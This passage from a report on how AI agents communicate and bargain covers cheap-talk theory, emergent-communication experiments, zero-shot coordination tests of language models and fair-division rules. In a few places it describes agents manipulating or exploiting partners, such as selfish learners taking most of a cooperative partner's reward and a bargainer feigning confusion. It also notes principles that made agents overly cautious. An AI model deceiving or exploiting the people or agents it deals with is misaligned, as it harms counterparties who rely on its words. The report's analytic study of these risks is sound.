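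A hypothetical example shows why patient sellers don't copy the signal. Suppose a precise asking price leads to a sale at $90 half the time, while a round one leads to a sale at $81 60% of the time. A seller who values keeping the item at $20 expects to gain $35 from the precise price and $36.60 from the round one. A seller who values keeping it at $60 expects to gain $15 from the precise price and $12.60 from the round one, so it does better with the precise price.

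Honest talk is also easier when there are several things to divide. In the two-good example from earlier, agent 1 gets 200 points from all of A, 100 from all of B and 150 from an even split. Suppose each agent names the good it prefers. If they name different goods, each takes the one it named, and if they name the same one, they split both goods evenly. If agent 2 names B, agent 1 gets 200 points by telling the truth and 150 by lying. If agent 2 names A, agent 1 gets 150 by telling the truth and 100 by lying. So agent 1 can credibly say which good it prefers, though it still can't credibly say how badly it needs the other one.

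Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser give an example in which talk is useful because buyers' tastes differ, even though only one item is for sale. A dealer has one car, red or blue, which cost $30. Half the buyers are enthusiasts, who would pay $48 for their favourite colour and $46 for the other. The rest would pay $40 for their favourite and nothing for the other. If the buyer names a favourite before learning the car's colour, the dealer charges $40 if the car matches and $46 if it doesn't. This raises the dealer's expected profit from $8 to $9 and the buyer's expected surplus from $0.50 to $2.

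However, the code produces this gain only if buyers tell the truth when doing so doesn't benefit them. An enthusiast would earn an average surplus of $4 whether it told the truth or lied about its favourite colour.

### An early test with learning agents

*Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) tested whether agents could learn to talk while bargaining. The agents were small neural networks that started with no language and learned by trial and error from their rewards. In each game, two of them divided a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, with up to five of each. Each agent had its own hidden values, from 0 to 10 points per item. They took turns, and either could end the game by accepting the other's latest proposal. If they ran out of turns, both got nothing.

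The researchers gave the agents two communication channels. One carried binding offers for how to divide the items. The other carried nonbinding messages, or "cheap talk", in strings of arbitrary symbols. Selfish agents were rewarded only for their own items, while others were rewarded for the total that both agents earned.

| Channels open | Joint efficiency, selfish agents | Joint efficiency, agents rewarded for the total |
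|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Symbols only | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Symbols and binding proposals | 0.87 | 0.92 |

Symbols alone did not help the selfish agents. Most of their messages repeated a single symbol, regardless of what was in the pool. They usually proposed to take everything, and the outcome switched back and forth between one agent getting everything and the other getting everything. Binding proposals did help. Between their first proposals and the final deal, the agent that went first gave up 0.24 of its maximum possible reward, and its partner gave up 0.18.

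The agents that were rewarded for the total did learn a code. One agent's messages described its values, while the other sent nothing useful and worked out the division. When Cao and colleagues trained a separate program to guess the first agent's values from the messages, it got 81% of them right, compared with 20% for guessing without any information.

Cao and colleagues concluded that cooperation is necessary for language to emerge, but most of the efficiency gain came from the shared reward. With no communication, the shared reward raised joint efficiency from 0.77 to 0.95, because an agent that takes every item it values does quite well for the pair. Symbols added only another 0.04. With both channels open, efficiency fell to 0.92, which the researchers attribute to difficulties in training.

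The symbols-only test was also harsh. The agents still made proposals, but their partners couldn't see them, so an agent had to accept or reject a division based on symbols that might have nothing to do with it. Few real negotiators would agree to that. The result is better evidence against accepting hidden offers than against talking while the offers are visible.

Cao and colleagues cite Crawford and Sobel in support, but in that model selfish players can still say something useful unless the bias exceeds a threshold.

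### Communication between selfish agents

*Emergent Communication under Competition* (Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues, 2021) tested the range between full cooperation and full conflict. In its game, a sender knows its target on a circle and a receiver chooses a point. The receiver's target lies at a fixed angle from the sender's, so the two want the same point at 0° and opposite points at 180°.

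Selfish agents learned to communicate in this game using standard learning methods, which contradicts the claim that agents must be fully cooperative to develop a language. They shared less information as the angle grew, and almost none at 120° and above. This fits Crawford and Sobel's prediction that communication shrinks as interests diverge.

Noukhovitch and colleagues also returned to the item-pool game and could not reproduce the earlier result with symbols alone. They found that one agent had an advantage, which it protected by hiding its proposal. When they changed how the game ends, selfish agents learned to communicate. So the original failure was probably due as much to the game's rules as to selfishness.

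The paper also distinguishes communication from manipulation, in which a message may change what the receiver does but leave it worse off than if it had heard nothing. A tester who only checks whether messages affect behaviour would count this as success, so they should also compare each side's own reward with what it gets when no messages are sent.

*Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) describes two further checks: whether the messages reflect what the sender knows or does, and whether they change what the receiver does. A tester needs both because the receiver may ignore informative messages. A drop in score when the channel is removed is weaker evidence of communication if the agents learned with the channel in place, because the extra network capacity may have helped them learn even if they never used it to communicate.

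More recently, *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) used a simple learning algorithm as the sender in Crawford and Sobel's game. The algorithm keeps a running estimate of each message's payoff for each value of x, and mostly sends the message with the highest estimate. The receiver always knows how the sender is currently using its messages and chooses the best response.

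With no bias, the learner escaped from babbling. If the sender happens to use one message slightly more often for one value of x, the receiver's response to that message moves slightly towards that value. This increases the sender's reward, so it uses the message for that value even more often. In all 1,000 simulations that started from babbling, with 21 possible values of x, the agents achieved at least 98% of the possible gain from communication.

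With a bias of 0.1 or 0.2, the code never settled. For low values of x, the sender kept switching to the message it had been using for the next value up, which got a slightly higher response. The receiver adjusted, so the sender moved on to another message, and the meanings kept rotating. Even so, both sides did better on average than in the best of Crawford and Sobel's equilibria, which allow only two messages at this level of bias.

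Strangers can't necessarily expect to do as well. The receiver benefits from the shifting code only because it knows what every message currently means, which an agent meeting the sender for the first time would not. Calvano and colleagues suspect that communication could collapse into babbling if the receiver learned more slowly than the sender. But they cite 2023 simulations by Daniele Condorelli and Massimiliano Furlan in which both sides were learning and still exchanged a lot of information.

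A shared language might help fix what each message means. When Calvano and colleagues gave every value of x a "natural" message, and either slightly reduced the sender's payoff for using a different one or had some receivers take messages literally, the learner tended to settle on the natural vocabulary. English could serve as that vocabulary for language-model agents, which bargain better when they can talk, even when their goals conflict sharply.

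These experiments suggest that selfish agents can learn to communicate if they share enough interests and the rules don't reward concealment. But none of the later studies matches the setting of two companies' agents bargaining for the first time. The agents in the circle game learned together, and the receiver in Calvano and colleagues' game had a perfect view of its partner's code.

### When to rely on something other than talk

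Messages are useful when a false one would hurt the sender as well as the receiver. This is true of messages about which goods an agent prefers, when it can deliver, and which of several equally good plans it intends to follow. But an agent can lie about the lowest price it would accept, or about a rival bid, without hurting itself, unless the receiver can check the claim. If the receiver can't check such a claim, it should give it little weight, however precise it sounds.

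For the division itself, binding offers are the safer choice between strangers. An agent that asks for something it doesn't want risks getting it, so its partner can learn something about its values from its offers, even if the agent is entirely selfish. The rules for ending the negotiation need some care. When Cao and colleagues gave their agents a fixed limit of ten turns, the first agent could wait until its last turn and make a lopsided offer, leaving its partner to accept or get nothing. They fixed this by varying the limit at random between four and ten turns.

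Repeated dealings can make talk more honest, because an agent that lies today may not be believed tomorrow. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser show that repetition can make talk useful even with a single good. But the future gains from honesty have to exceed the immediate gain from lying. In their example of the buyer's code, lying gains the $50 buyer $24 on average, while a working code is worth only $0.20 a round to the buyer. If the seller's only punishment is to stop listening, the buyer would need to expect at least 120 more rounds before honesty was more profitable than lying.

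The seller would also have to notice the lie. A $50 buyer that sends message A will buy at $10 and refuse at $100, just as a $10 buyer would. The seller could become suspicious only after many rounds, and only if it heard A much more than 70% of the time. Repetition is therefore more useful for claims that later events will confirm or refute, such as a promised delivery date, than for claims about private values.

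A shared reward removes the motive to lie, and it is a good choice when one company owns both agents or two companies have agreed to pool the proceeds. Giving it to only one side is dangerous. Cao and colleagues also trained selfish agents in communities that included partners rewarded for the joint total. When tested against those partners, the selfish agents took between 76% and 100% of the reward they could have earned. They usually took more when they could recognise each partner. In one condition, this raised their share from 81% to 96%.

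## Communicating with a partner whose use of words is unknown

Two agents that want the same outcome and have no reason to lie can still fail because they use a signal differently. *Zero-shot coordination* is the problem of working with an unfamiliar partner without practising together or agreeing on a code. The agents' builders may agree on general principles in advance, but not on what a particular signal will mean in a particular game.

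*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, University of Oxford, 2026) tested language models on small games of this kind. Both players always get the same reward, so neither can gain by misleading the other, and bluffing can't explain the failures. For the same reason, the results are a poor guide to what happens when one agent benefits from the confusion.

### Opposite codes for a cat and a dog

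In the Cat and Dog game, a wall separates two players, Alice and Bob. Alice sees either a cat or a dog on her side and chooses one of four actions:

- end the game, which earns the pair 1 point
- remove the wall so that Bob can see the animal, which costs 5 points
- turn on a light on Bob's side, which is free
- leave the light off, which is also free

Unless Alice has ended the game, Bob then either guesses the animal or stops for half a point. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Removing the wall lets Bob see the answer, so it nets 5 points.

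One player could use the light to tell the other the answer without a penalty if both knew the code. But "on means cat" would work just as well as "on means dog", and the players can't talk beforehand to choose one.

In one game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini reasoned that neither code was inherently better and considered taking the guaranteed 5 points. It then turned on the light to signal a cat, because an action "usually" goes with the first option. GPT-5.2 reasoned that the "natural convention" was for the light to mean a dog, so it guessed dog, and the pair lost 10 points.

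Gemini used the same code every time, so it did well with a copy of itself. A developer who tested it only in self-play would not have found the problem.

Other agents had no code. When the researchers prompted each model 100 times from the same position, Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned on the light whichever animal they saw, so a partner could not have learned anything from the light. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, removed the wall, which is the best choice with a stranger.

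After GPT-5.2 learned that its partner was a copy of itself, it removed the wall about 5% of the time, down from about 75%, and turned on the light for both animals. If each model had a stable idea of which code was natural, it should have done better with this information. Sinishaw and colleagues found that most models did well with copies of themselves in matching games, but this task is harder because Alice has to act differently for each animal and Bob has to work out her rule.

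Hayler and colleagues also had five models each write six programs that played both roles, then paired the programs in different ways.

| Average score in Cat and Dog | No added principles | With shared written principles |
|---|---|---|
| Each program with itself | 9.75 | 5.50 |
| Two programs from the same model | 2.41 | 4.55 |
| Programs from different models | −0.51 | 4.46 |

Many programs put the animals and the states of the light in order, then matched the first animal with the first state. They put the animals in alphabetical order, with "cat" before "dog". Some put "on" before "off", although that isn't alphabetical, so turning the light on meant a cat. Others treated "off" as 0 and "on" as 1, which put "off" first, so turning the light on meant a dog. The order of the animals also depends on the language, since in German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

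Even programs written by the same model could be incompatible. Programs by Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 9.17 when paired with a copy of themselves but −7.50 when paired with one another, although the second average comes from only three pairings. So knowing which company's model a partner runs on may not be enough to predict how it will use a signal.

### When an ambiguous signal is worth sending

Let p be the probability that Bob reads the light as Alice intends. If he always guesses, the pair's expected reward from the signal is 10p − 10(1 − p), or 20p − 10. This exceeds the 5 points from removing the wall only if p is above 0.75. With two equally likely codes, p is 0.5 and the expected reward is 0.

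The threshold is higher if Bob might stop instead of guessing. If there is a one in five chance of that, p has to be above about 0.81. Bob's own threshold is lower because he can no longer get the 5 points. Once the light is his only clue, guessing is better than stopping if he is more than 52.5% sure of the code.

The same calculation applies to the earlier two-good bargaining problem, in which the efficient division gives each agent 200 points and an even split gives each 150. The offer "A 100/0, B 0/100" can be read in two ways, while "50/50" for each good can be read in only one. Suppose agent 1 can make one last offer. If agent 2 misreads the efficient offer, it either refuses, or accepts and claims the wrong good. In both cases the agents get nothing, provided the rules cancel excessive claims. The efficient offer is then worth 200p, so it again beats the even split only if p is above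 0.75.

Agent 1 can take more risk earlier in the negotiation. If a misreading only delays the even split and reduces each agent's payoff by 10 points, the efficient offer is worth 200p + 140(1 − p), where p is the probability that the other agent reads it correctly. This is more than the 150 points from an immediate even split whenever p is above one in six.

Hayler and colleagues also tested a ten-round version of the Cat and Dog game, with coloured levers in place of the animals. Revealing the answer every round earns 50 points. If both players can see whether each guess was right, they could try a code and reverse it if the first guess fails. This would earn 100 points if the first guess is right and 80 if not, an average of 90. When paired with themselves, GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7 points and Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8. Pairs of programs written by different models averaged only 25.5, which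 implies that many failed to fix the mismatch within ten rounds. The researchers did not test prompted agents from different companies on this version.

In English, being clear usually takes much less effort than removing the wall, since "I get all of A and you get all of B" is only a few words longer. But an agent that thinks its own notation is the natural one will not see the need for the extra words.

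### More reasoning and shared principles

More time to reason did not reliably help. GPT-5 mini's average in Cat and Dog fell from 3.23 at low reasoning effort to 0.86 at high effort, because it more often invented a convention and assumed that its partner would follow it. Some newer models improved with higher effort. Claude Opus 5 never removed the wall at low effort but did so 74% of the time at high effort, and Grok 4.5 rose from 26% to 49%. GPT-5.6 Sol rose only from 6% to 11%, well below the older GPT-5.2.

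Hayler and colleagues then added a short set of principles to every agent's instructions. The agent was to avoid any action that relies on an arbitrary convention, and to test for this by asking whether an equivalent code could replace the one being considered and whether the two players could swap the roles that the plan assigns them.

With these principles, four models scored exactly 5 in every Cat and Dog game, in all 16 combinations of Alice and Bob. Without them, the average across the same combinations was 3.3. Showing the agents examples of good play in other games raised it to 4.3. These averages come from only five games per combination, but the improvement with the principles is clear.

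The builders have to agree on the principles first, so the principles are a small piece of shared protocol. They can still help an agent that adopts them alone. For example, if Alice removes the wall, Bob can name the animal in front of him without special instructions.

The principles also made agents too cautious. In the ten-round game, GPT-5.2 and Grok both dropped to 50 points because they revealed the answer every time and never built a code. The study's failure rate doesn't reflect this loss because it counts only totals of 49.5 or less as failures. In another game, two agents had to cross a fragile bridge one at a time, and each waited for the other to go first. Grok's failure rate rose from 14% to 30%.

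An automated search produced a second set of principles, under which agents should prefer actions that make sense under several readings and avoid those that work only if the partner guesses one unstated reason. This set is about a third as long as the handwritten one and worked better with Grok. Neither set improved scores in a simplified form of the card game Hanabi, where players often lost because the one receiving a hint assumed a convention that the one giving it did not follow.

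### Other-play

*Other-play*, a training method from 2020, builds a similar caution into agents that learn by trial and error. Hayler and colleagues describe it as a rule that makes an agent's behaviour respect the game's symmetries. A symmetry is a relabelling that leaves the rewards unchanged, such as swapping "cat" and "dog" throughout.

During training, the agent plays with a copy of itself that sees the game with its labels randomly reassigned. An agent that uses the code "on means cat" earns 10 points when the labels match and −10 when they don't, which averages to zero. Removing the wall earns 5 points in both cases, so the agent learns to remove the wall. In ordinary self-play, the code would earn 10 points every time.

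Methods like other-play work only if the trainer knows which labels are interchangeable. If the trainer treats too many labels as interchangeable, the agents lose clues they could have used. In one card game, a safe option was worth 8 points and two equally good codes were worth 10. These methods choose the safe option. Programs from different language models averaged 9.53 points, because nearly all of them matched the first letter with the first number. When Hayler and colleagues added their handwritten principles, the average fell to 7.10.

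Labels can also make players disagree when they otherwise would not. In a game with several levers, both players had to pull the same one. One lever had a slightly higher payoff than the others, at 1.01, and another was marked with a big red arrow. Either lever would have worked if both players had chosen it, but Gemini 3 Pro's programs chose the one with the higher payoff, while Claude Opus 4.5's chose the one with the arrow in all six runs.

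Ordinary words lie somewhere between arbitrary signals and fixed codes. Competent English speakers agree on what "yes" means, so an agent should not treat it as an arbitrary signal. But "a case" or "soon" may be as unreliable as one. An agent has to judge which of its words a stranger will read as intended, and the evidence so far is that models are poor at this, even in games with only two possible signals.

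### Not knowing which words the partner has

*Language Barriers* (Blume and Board, 2009) presents a mathematical model of communication between parties that share only part of a language. In the main version, the sender may lack some of the available messages, and the receiver doesn't know which ones. Most of the results assume that the sender and receiver have identical interests.

In their first example, restated in terms of the warehouse from earlier, the sender needs a share x of the space, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The receiver allots a share a, and both lose (x − a)², so they both want the allotment to match the need. The sender can always stay silent. With probability p, it also has a word for a large need, such as "bulky".

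A sender that has the word uses it when x is above some cutoff c. The receiver then works out its best response to each message:

- After "bulky", x lies between c and 1, so the receiver allots the midpoint, (1 + c)/2.
- After silence, there are two possibilities. A sender without the word could have any need, with an average of 1/2. A sender with the word must have a need below c, with an average of c/2. The receiver weights these averages by 1 − p and pc.

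At the cutoff c, the sender is indifferent between the two responses, so c lies halfway between them. The solution is c = (4p + √(9 − 8p) − 3)/(4p). When p is 0.5, c is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618.

| | Sender has the word half the time | Sender always has the word |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff for saying "bulky" | 0.618 | 0.5 |
| Allotment after silence | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Allotment after "bulky" | 0.81 | 0.75 |
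| Average squared error | 0.061 | 0.021 |

With no messages, the average squared error would be 0.083. The half-shared word is therefore worth using, even though it reduces the error much less than a fully shared one.

Some of the remaining error occurs because half of the senders lack the word "bulky". If the receiver knew which senders had the word, the average error would fall from 0.061 to 0.052, so not knowing the partner's vocabulary accounts for 0.009 of the error.

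This uncertainty also makes silence ambiguous. Silence from a sender that has the word means that x is below 0.618, so the best allotment is 0.31, but silence from a sender that lacks the word gives no information about x, so the best allotment is 0.5. The receiver chooses 0.43, and would want to change it if it knew which kind of sender it had.

Because other senders lack the word for a large need, silence now brings 0.43 rather than 0.25. A sender that needs 0.55 of the warehouse therefore does better by saying nothing, even if it knows the word.

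When a software agent's message leaves out a field, the recipient may not know why. A supplier whose offer has no delivery date may be flexible about delivery, or its software may have no field for one. The buyer will sometimes be wrong whether it takes the omission as a sign of flexibility or ignores it.

A sender can be just as unsure about the effect of its own words. In Blume and Board's second example, every sender has words for "low" and "high", some also have "medium", and some receivers know which senders have all three. Suppose half of the senders have "medium" and half of the receivers know which ones do. When a sender with all three words says "low", it can't tell whether the receiver knows this and will allot about 0.17, or doesn't know and will allot about 0.22.

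Blume and Board prove that when interests are identical, every sender in the best arrangement still uses all the words it has. So an agent shouldn't give up a useful term just because some partners won't know it, though it should allow for that possibility when it interprets a reply. According to the version published as *Language Barriers* (2013), communication can suffer badly even when both sides know their vocabularies are adequate.

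Communication can fail because one side is uncertain about what the other knows. Blume (2018), in *Failure of common knowledge of language in common-interest communication games*, shows that two parties may be unable to reach the best outcome even if each knows that the sender has enough messages to say everything relevant. For example, the receiver may know that the sender has a certain word, while the sender is unsure whether the receiver knows this. The sender then can't predict how the receiver will interpret a different word.

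### How an imperfect language can help biased agents

When interests conflict, a gap in the language can make honest talk easier. Blume and Board cite an example by the economist Roger Myerson in which two parties can't communicate usefully over a perfect channel but can with a carrier pigeon that sometimes gets lost.

Crawford and Sobel's biased sender, from the previous section, now wants x + 1/4 of the warehouse instead of x. With a fully shared language, a bias this large makes the sender's messages worthless.

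If there is a 10% chance that the sender lacks the word "bulky", Blume and Board's construction gives an equilibrium in which a sender with the word stays silent if x is below 1/6 and otherwise says "bulky". The receiver allots 1/4 after silence and 7/12, or about 0.58, after "bulky".

A sender with x = 0.10 wants 0.35 of the warehouse. It gets 0.25 if it stays silent and 0.58 if it says "bulky", so silence gets it closer to what it wants. If every sender had the word, silence would be a sure sign of a need below 1/6, and the receiver would give a silent sender only 1/12. This sender would then do better to exaggerate and say "bulky". Silence gets a larger share than that because a few senders don't have the word.

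The receiver's average squared error falls from 0.083 to 0.0625, and the sender's average loss falls by the same amount. Blume and Board show that a suitable gap in the language can always do as well as the best possible neutral mediator, a third party that takes the sender's report and passes a recommendation to the receiver.

A builder can't do much with this. Both sides have to know the bias and the chance that the word is missing, and that chance has to be about right. Two strangers who have never checked their vocabularies are unlikely to get the right chance by luck. The benefit can also be tiny. With a bias of 1/20, the best imperfect language would lower the receiver's average error only from 0.0159 to 0.0158.

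Partial understanding can also help in other models. In *Partial Language Competence* (Hagenbach and Koessler, 2019), agents can send any message but may not know what response it will bring. The paper's example is a French tourist in China who can point at any item on a menu without knowing which dishes are rice and which are noodles. If three quarters of the restaurant's dishes are rice, the tourist expects each item to be rice with that probability.

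Language models may be limited less by missing words than by not knowing how a particular partner will interpret them, since a model can produce almost any term. Hagenbach and Koessler study a biased sender that understands more messages when its true value is higher, just as a more skilled job candidate knows more jargon. In their equilibrium, senders below a certain value tell the exact truth, and the rest all send the same message. Both sides do better than in any equilibrium with full understanding.

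Blume (2025), in *Correlation through Language Games*, finds a related effect in Chicken, a game in which each player wants the other to give way and the worst result is that neither does. A mediator could help by privately telling each player what to do. Two players talking directly can't normally copy this, because both hear everything. But if each is unsure what the other understood, a short conversation can leave them with different information. Blume shows that, with the right limits on understanding, the players can reach any outcome that such a mediator could achieve.

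### Richer communication

Giovannoni and Xiong (2019), in *Communication under language barriers*, prove that if communication is rich enough, parties with any language barrier of Blume and Board's kind can reach every equilibrium outcome that they could reach with a fully shared language. Hagenbach and Koessler explain "rich enough" as being able to send messages several times.

Someone who knows only "yes" and "no" in a foreign language can say little in one answer, but can convey a price by answering a series of questions. Negotiating agents can usually exchange many messages, so a missing term need not stop them.

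The theorem describes an equilibrium, which assumes that each side already knows how the other uses each sequence of messages. It doesn't show how strangers would learn this. It also promises no more than a fully shared language would have allowed. If a buyer has no reason to reveal its maximum price, more messages will not make its claims credible.

### Trying interpretations until one works

An agent that doesn't know its partner's code may be able to discover it by acting on a guess and watching what happens. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication* (Goldreich, Juba and Sudan, 2011) analyses when this is enough. In its basic model, a user wants something done and a server could help, but the two may not share a language. One example is a computer that doesn't know its printer's file format.

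They judge success by whether the user achieves its goal, so the user needs to understand its partner only as far as the goal requires. The crucial requirement is *sensing*, which means that the user can tell whether it is making progress. The method is then simple:

1. List the possible interpretations, starting with the most likely.
2. Act on the first one.
3. If there is no progress, move on to the next.
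4. Stay with an interpretation for as long as it works.

Sensing must be *safe*, meaning that a lack of progress eventually triggers a warning. Otherwise, the user could keep a wrong interpretation forever. It must also be *viable*, meaning that at least one good interpretation works without constant false alarms, which could lead the user to discard it.

Goldreich and colleagues prove that a user with suitable sensing can achieve its goal with every server in a class of helpful servers. A server is helpful if some strategy would succeed with it, even if the user doesn't yet know that strategy.

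The restaurant from the start of the report could use this method if it ordered from the same supplier every week. It might first assume that a case holds twelve bottles. If each case arrives with six, it would change its interpretation and order twice as many cases next time, so only one delivery would be short.

The main theorem covers goals that go on indefinitely, and it counts a user as successful if its failures eventually stop. But Goldreich and colleagues show that for a one-off task, such as a single purchase, the user needs sensing to finish reliably. It must be able to tell that it has succeeded before it stops.

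### What the search costs

An agent makes more mistakes the later the right interpretation comes in its list. An agent bargaining in English should therefore start with the usual meanings of the words and try stranger readings only when those fail.

The list of possibilities a user has to try can be very long. Goldreich and colleagues illustrate this with servers that ignore any message that doesn't begin with the right password. A password of n binary digits has 2ⁿ possible values, and the user has no better method than trying them. In the simplest case, where each round without success counts as an error, there is some password for which the user makes at least 2ⁿ⁻² errors on average, or about 262,000 for 20 digits.

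Each ambiguous detail in an offer multiplies the number of ways to read it. An offer with ten details, each with two possible readings, can be read in 1,024 ways. An agent that can observe only whether the whole offer succeeds or fails may have to try a large share of them. If it can check each detail separately, it needs only ten checks. "No deal" is therefore much less useful feedback than "I can't accept that delivery date".

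Goldreich and colleagues suspect that much faster searches are possible for some natural classes of partner. They present their method as proof that the problem is solvable, and advise against using it as it stands. They also show that a user can benefit from practising on small problems it doesn't need to solve, because mistakes on those do little harm. For example, a restaurant could order one case of a product before ordering fifty.

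Resetting the server also helps, because it undoes the damage from earlier attempts. A negotiator usually can't reset its partner, which will remember every offer, including those made only to test an interpretation, and may use them to work out how far the negotiator is willing to go.

### What a bargainer can and cannot sense

A bargaining agent can calculate what a deal is worth to it under its own reading of the terms, see whether the other side accepts, and later count what arrives. Each of these is useful, but acceptance is weak evidence that both sides understand the terms the same way, as the "50/50" offer showed.

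An offer with very different consequences under each reading is a better test. If agent 1 suggests "A 90/10, B 90/10" without committing itself, the offer is worth 30 points to agent 2 under one reading and 270 under the other. An honest agent 2 will reject the offer if it thinks it would get the small shares and welcome the offer if it thinks it would get the large ones, so its reaction shows which notation it uses.

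A partner that gains from being misunderstood can make this test unreliable. It may understand the offer but pretend to have read it the other way. It may also reject an offer that it understands and likes, claiming to be confused, to see whether the next one is better. Agent 1 sees the same reply whether the confusion is real or pretended.

The supplier in the restaurant example may prefer not to clear up confusion about whether a case holds six or twelve bottles. Suppose it charges $60 a case, and each bottle is worth $6 to the restaurant and costs the supplier $5. With twelve bottles in a case, the restaurant gains $12 and the supplier gains nothing. With six, the restaurant loses $24 and the supplier gains $30. If the restaurant asks whether it will get a full case, the supplier can truthfully say yes in either case. The restaurant will notice the problem only when it counts the bottles,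 by which time it may have paid.

Goldreich and colleagues consider parties with separate goals. Each can achieve its own goal by searching if the other's behavior makes this possible, and both succeed if each one's search also allows the other to achieve its goal. But their theorem assumes this helpfulness. If the supplier will never sell twelve bottles for $60, no choice of words will get the restaurant that deal. Because a refusal doesn't reveal its cause, the restaurant could keep trying new interpretations forever. An agent that searches this way therefore needs a limit on how long it will try.

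The restaurant also needs evidence that doesn't depend on the supplier's goodwill. Goldreich and colleagues prove that if a strong form of sensing is reliable with a wide enough range of helpful partners, it must be reliable with unhelpful ones too. Counting the bottles is reliable even with an unhelpful supplier, whereas asking the supplier "Do we understand each other?" is not. The count can show that the restaurant received what it expected, but not that the supplier would have refused terms better for the restaurant.

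## Agents that hold different principles of fair division

Agents that communicate clearly and honestly can still disagree because they hold different but reasonable principles of division, a problem called normative disagreement. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a version of Bach or Stravinsky, a game about two people who want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers.

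Agents 1 and 2 each choose B or S without seeing the other's choice. If both choose B, agent 1 gets 4 points and agent 2 gets 1. If both choose S, each gets 2. If they choose differently, both get nothing.

Suppose agent 1 follows the rule "maximise the total" and agent 2 follows the rule "make the smaller payoff as large as possible". Agent 1 chooses B because its total is 5 instead of 4. Agent 2 chooses S because the worse-off side then gets 2 instead of 1. Both end up with nothing. They also end up with nothing if they swap rules, although each then chooses the option that is worse for itself, so the failure doesn't require greed.

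Unlike with the light signals in the previous section, the agents' owners also have a stake in which rule wins.

### Four rules for dividing a gain

Write V₁ and V₂ for the two agents' payoffs from a deal, and d₁ and d₂ for what they get with no deal. Four rules are common in bargaining theory:

- The *utilitarian* rule maximises V₁ + V₂.
- The *egalitarian* rule maximises the smaller of the two gains, V₁ − d₁ and V₂ − d₂.
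- The *Nash* rule maximises the product of the gains, (V₁ − d₁)(V₂ − d₂).
- The *Kalai-Smorodinsky* rule picks the Pareto-optimal outcome that gives each side the same fraction of the largest gain it could have had.

In the concert game, d₁ and d₂ are both zero. The utilitarian rule picks B and the egalitarian rule picks S. The product of the payoffs is 4 in both cases, but the agents can raise the product of their expected payoffs to 4.5 by letting a coin toss that both can see decide between B and S. They then expect 3 points and 1.5 points. If the chance of S is t, the product is (4 − 2t)(1 + t), which is largest when t is one half.

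The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule also picks the coin toss, because 3 is 75% of agent 1's best result and 1.5 is 75% of agent 2's. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) lists an equal-loss rule, under which both agents fall short of their best result by the same amount. Here that means choosing S only a third of the time.

All four main rules are Pareto-optimal and impartial, meaning that it makes no difference which agent is called agent 1. They differ in other properties:

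| Rule | Choice in the concert game | Unaffected by rescaling one side's points | Unaffected by removing options it did not choose | Better options never leave either side worse off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | B | No | Yes | No |
| Egalitarian | S | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nash | Coin toss | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Coin toss | Yes | No | Yes |

No rule has all three properties, so an agent's builder has to decide which one to give up. Rescaling causes the most trouble in practice. Suppose agent 2 measures its payoffs in units a fifth as large, so that B is worth 4 to agent 1 and 5 to agent 2, and S is worth 2 and 10. The outcomes are the same as before, but the utilitarian rule now picks S and the egalitarian rule picks B. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules still pick the coin toss. Two agents that share the utilitarian or egalitarian rule could therefore disagree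 because they use different scales.

Fairness rules conflict less when the game is symmetric. If B gave the two agents 3 and 2, and S gave them 2 and 3, a coin toss would satisfy every impartial rule and give each agent 2.5 on average. A test that uses only symmetric problems can therefore miss normative disagreement completely.

Impartiality also rules out some demands. If the options pay (15, 10) and (1, 11), no impartial rule favours the second, because the first option's higher payoff and lower payoff both exceed those of the second (15 against 11, and 10 against 1). An agent that insists on the second option is bargaining for its own advantage rather than applying an impartial rule.

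### An experiment with separately trained agents

Stastny and colleagues tested whether learning methods designed to produce cooperation still work when agents can cooperate in more than one way. Two of their four games have a single cooperative outcome. One is the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The other is the Coin Game, in which a red player and a blue player collect coins on a grid. A player earns 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Together, they do best when each takes only coins of their own colour.

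The other two games, a repeated version of the concert game and a bargaining version of the Coin Game, are asymmetric bargaining problems. In this Coin Game, the grid holds two coins at a time, one shared and one private. Both players must step on the shared coin together to collect it, while only the player of the matching colour can take the private one. Always taking the shared coin gives the highest total reward but benefits one player more. A rule that also accounts for inequality lets the less favoured player sometimes take a private coin.

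The researchers tested two learning methods. With Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), an agent adjusts its strategy while taking into account how the change will affect what its opponent learns. LOLA has no explicit welfare function. The other method, a form of approximate Markov tit-for-tat, does have one, and works as follows:

1. Train a cooperative strategy that maximises the chosen welfare function.
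2. Train a punishment strategy that makes the other player's reward as small as possible.
3. During play, compare what the other player earns with what it would have earned by cooperating.
4. If it has gained by departing from the cooperative strategy, punish it for a while, then return to cooperation.

Some of the tit-for-tat agents maximised the total reward, while others maximised the total minus a penalty for inequality. To avoid favouring either rule, the researchers scored each result under both and kept the higher score. A score of 0 means cooperation failed, and 1 means the result was the best possible under at least one rule. In the concert game, agreeing on B or S would therefore count as a full success.

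When a game had one cooperative outcome, separately trained agents usually cooperated. In the bargaining games, separately trained agents did slightly worse than agents trained together if they followed the same rule, and much worse if they followed different ones. LOLA agents had the same problem without being given a rule. In the concert game, some training runs settled on B and others on S. Agents from the same run did well together, but agents from different runs often failed when paired.

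The experiment is better evidence of how the failure happens than of how often to expect it. The agents were small networks that each followed one of two rules, and the researchers discarded some training runs, including those in which agents settled on S despite being trained to maximise the total. In the bargaining Coin Game, LOLA produced mostly egalitarian agents, so that game provides little evidence about how LOLA agents with different rules interact.

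### When a fair move looks like defection

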